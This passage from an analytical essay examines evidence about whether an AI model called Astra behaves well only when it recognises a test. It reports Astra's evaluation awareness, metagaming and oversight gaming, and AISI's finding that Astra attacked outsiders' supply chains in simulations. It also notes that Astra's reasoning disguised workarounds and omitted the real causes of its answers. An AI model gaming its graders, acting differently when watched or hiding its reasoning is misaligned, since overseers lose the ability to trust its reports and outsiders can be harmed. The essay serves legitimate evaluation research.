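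In the simulated coding tasks described earlier, Astra received 53% fewer severe flags than Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. If Astra had behaved well mainly when it mentioned a test, excluding those tasks should have narrowed the gap.

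A simple calculation shows how much unspoken awareness the sceptical explanation requires. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate b when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

b · (1 − a)

Astra's underlying rate could match Sol's measured rate only if Astra recognised about 53% of the simulated coding tasks as simulated, more than five times the share in which it said so. That much unstated recognition is possible, but it would be a lot for tasks built from real work. When Sol, another OpenAI model, was given a real and a simulated transcript and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra may be better at noticing the difference.

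Apollo's tests are easier to recognise. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. On the label-falsification task, the sceptical explanation could hold only if Astra recognised 99.5% of the runs as tests. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The low rates don't show that Astra was pretending either.

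### Metagaming

Metagaming is a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which includes more than suspecting a test. OpenAI looks for it with a model that monitors the chain of thought. The monitor found relatively little metagaming in the simulated coding tasks, and almost the same rate in real use. It found much more on the problems with a planted target, where Astra mostly reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built.

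Metagaming increased slightly during training, by an amount that varied between datasets, as it had for Sol. We would expect a rise under the grader policy, because reinforcement learning rewards an accurate picture of the grader. But a model can think about its grader without acting differently, and we can't conclude from the rise that conduct criteria caused it.

OpenAI therefore also tracks a narrower category, oversight gaming, in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. An agent that leaves a target alone because it is planted is gaming the oversight, while one that notices the plant but would have left the target alone anyway is only metagaming. The monitor has to distinguish the two from the order and content of the written reasoning, and OpenAI notes that this judgement does not establish what caused the behaviour.

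### The dispute over Astra's alignment

At its launch, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The news site Transformer called the claim irresponsible because Astra often recognised evaluations and had become much harder to monitor. It quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated an earlier incident at OpenAI. He found it discouraging that specific kinds of misconduct had gone from common to almost absent, because this looked like covering up particular problems without changing the drives behind them.

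Other critics pointed out that the drops to zero came in tests resembling that incident, while the drop in more ordinary coding tasks was only by half. They also argued that a planted target is where a capable model would most expect to be caught. On this view, a perfect score there is more worrying than a moderate improvement.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the safety report, OpenAI added the details given earlier about how its tests relate to Astra's training. It also said that finding no failures does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. It renamed the measure of oversight gaming and stressed that all its metagaming figures cover only what a model writes down.

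The clarification answers the simplest version of the charge, that OpenAI trained on the test. It does not answer Greenblatt's, because a general penalty for cheating could also teach a model to expect graders to catch more kinds of cheating. The critics go too far, though, if they count both a high breach rate and a zero rate as signs of misalignment, since a model that respected the rule would also score zero. The zero is poor evidence of whether a model respects the rule or only its grader, and the halving on ordinary work is better evidence of real improvement.

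AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) challenges the broad claim more directly. It reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than either Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra behaves better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests but worse in AISI's, where several Anthropic models did much better.

### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

Much of this evidence comes from the chain of thought, and there are several reasons not to take it at face value. The most basic is that a model doesn't write down everything that affects its answer. Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's and more often empty. Transformer reports that, in AISI's tests, Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, even when the problems would take a human expert about half an hour.

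A model's written reasoning can also omit the real cause of its behaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, mentioning the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning appeared independent of that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described getting round a constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but written reasoning can mislead readers even when nobody intends it to.

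Astra can also shape its reasoning on request far better than earlier models. It followed OpenAI's instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This makes a clean chain of thought less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra uses the ability to look well behaved. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training.

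An incriminating chain of thought is therefore more informative than one with no sign of misconduct, but the monitor may still mistake a passing remark about graders for the reason behind an action.

### Experiments that would separate the policies

A better test would change one condition at a time and measure what the model does. The replay of the Mythos 5 incident offers a way to do this, because editing a summary changes the model's information without changing the task.

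Researchers could vary how much a model gains by breaking the rule. For example, they could make the permitted route succeed 80%, 40% or 0% of the time and plot the breach rate against the gain. The line would be flat for a model that follows the rule regardless of the gain, while a model that breaks the rule when the gain is large enough would show a jump at the gain where it starts to do so.

To tell whether a model respects a rule or only its grader, researchers need a test in which the two conflict. The user could forbid a shortcut while the task description says that the grader scores only the result and will never examine the method. A model that respects the rule should still obey the user. This test is more informative than hiding the grader, because a model may treat a sudden promise of privacy as a sign of a trap. A model might also suspect the statement about the grader, so researchers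 would need many versions of it.

A model's belief that it is being tested is harder to manipulate. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity could try to weaken its representation of being tested, then see whether it breaks the rule more often. They would need a control that disturbs the model equally in an unrelated way, since any interference might make the model more error-prone.

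None of these tests has much value until researchers know it can distinguish the policies. They could check by deliberately training small models to follow each policy, much as Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge. One group would lose reward for every breach, another only for breaches in tasks with a visible sign of inspection, and a third would lose a fixed amount per breach that large gains could exceed. Evaluators would then use the tests to try to identify each model's policy without knowing how it was trained. If they could not, they would have little basis for deciding which policy Astra follows.
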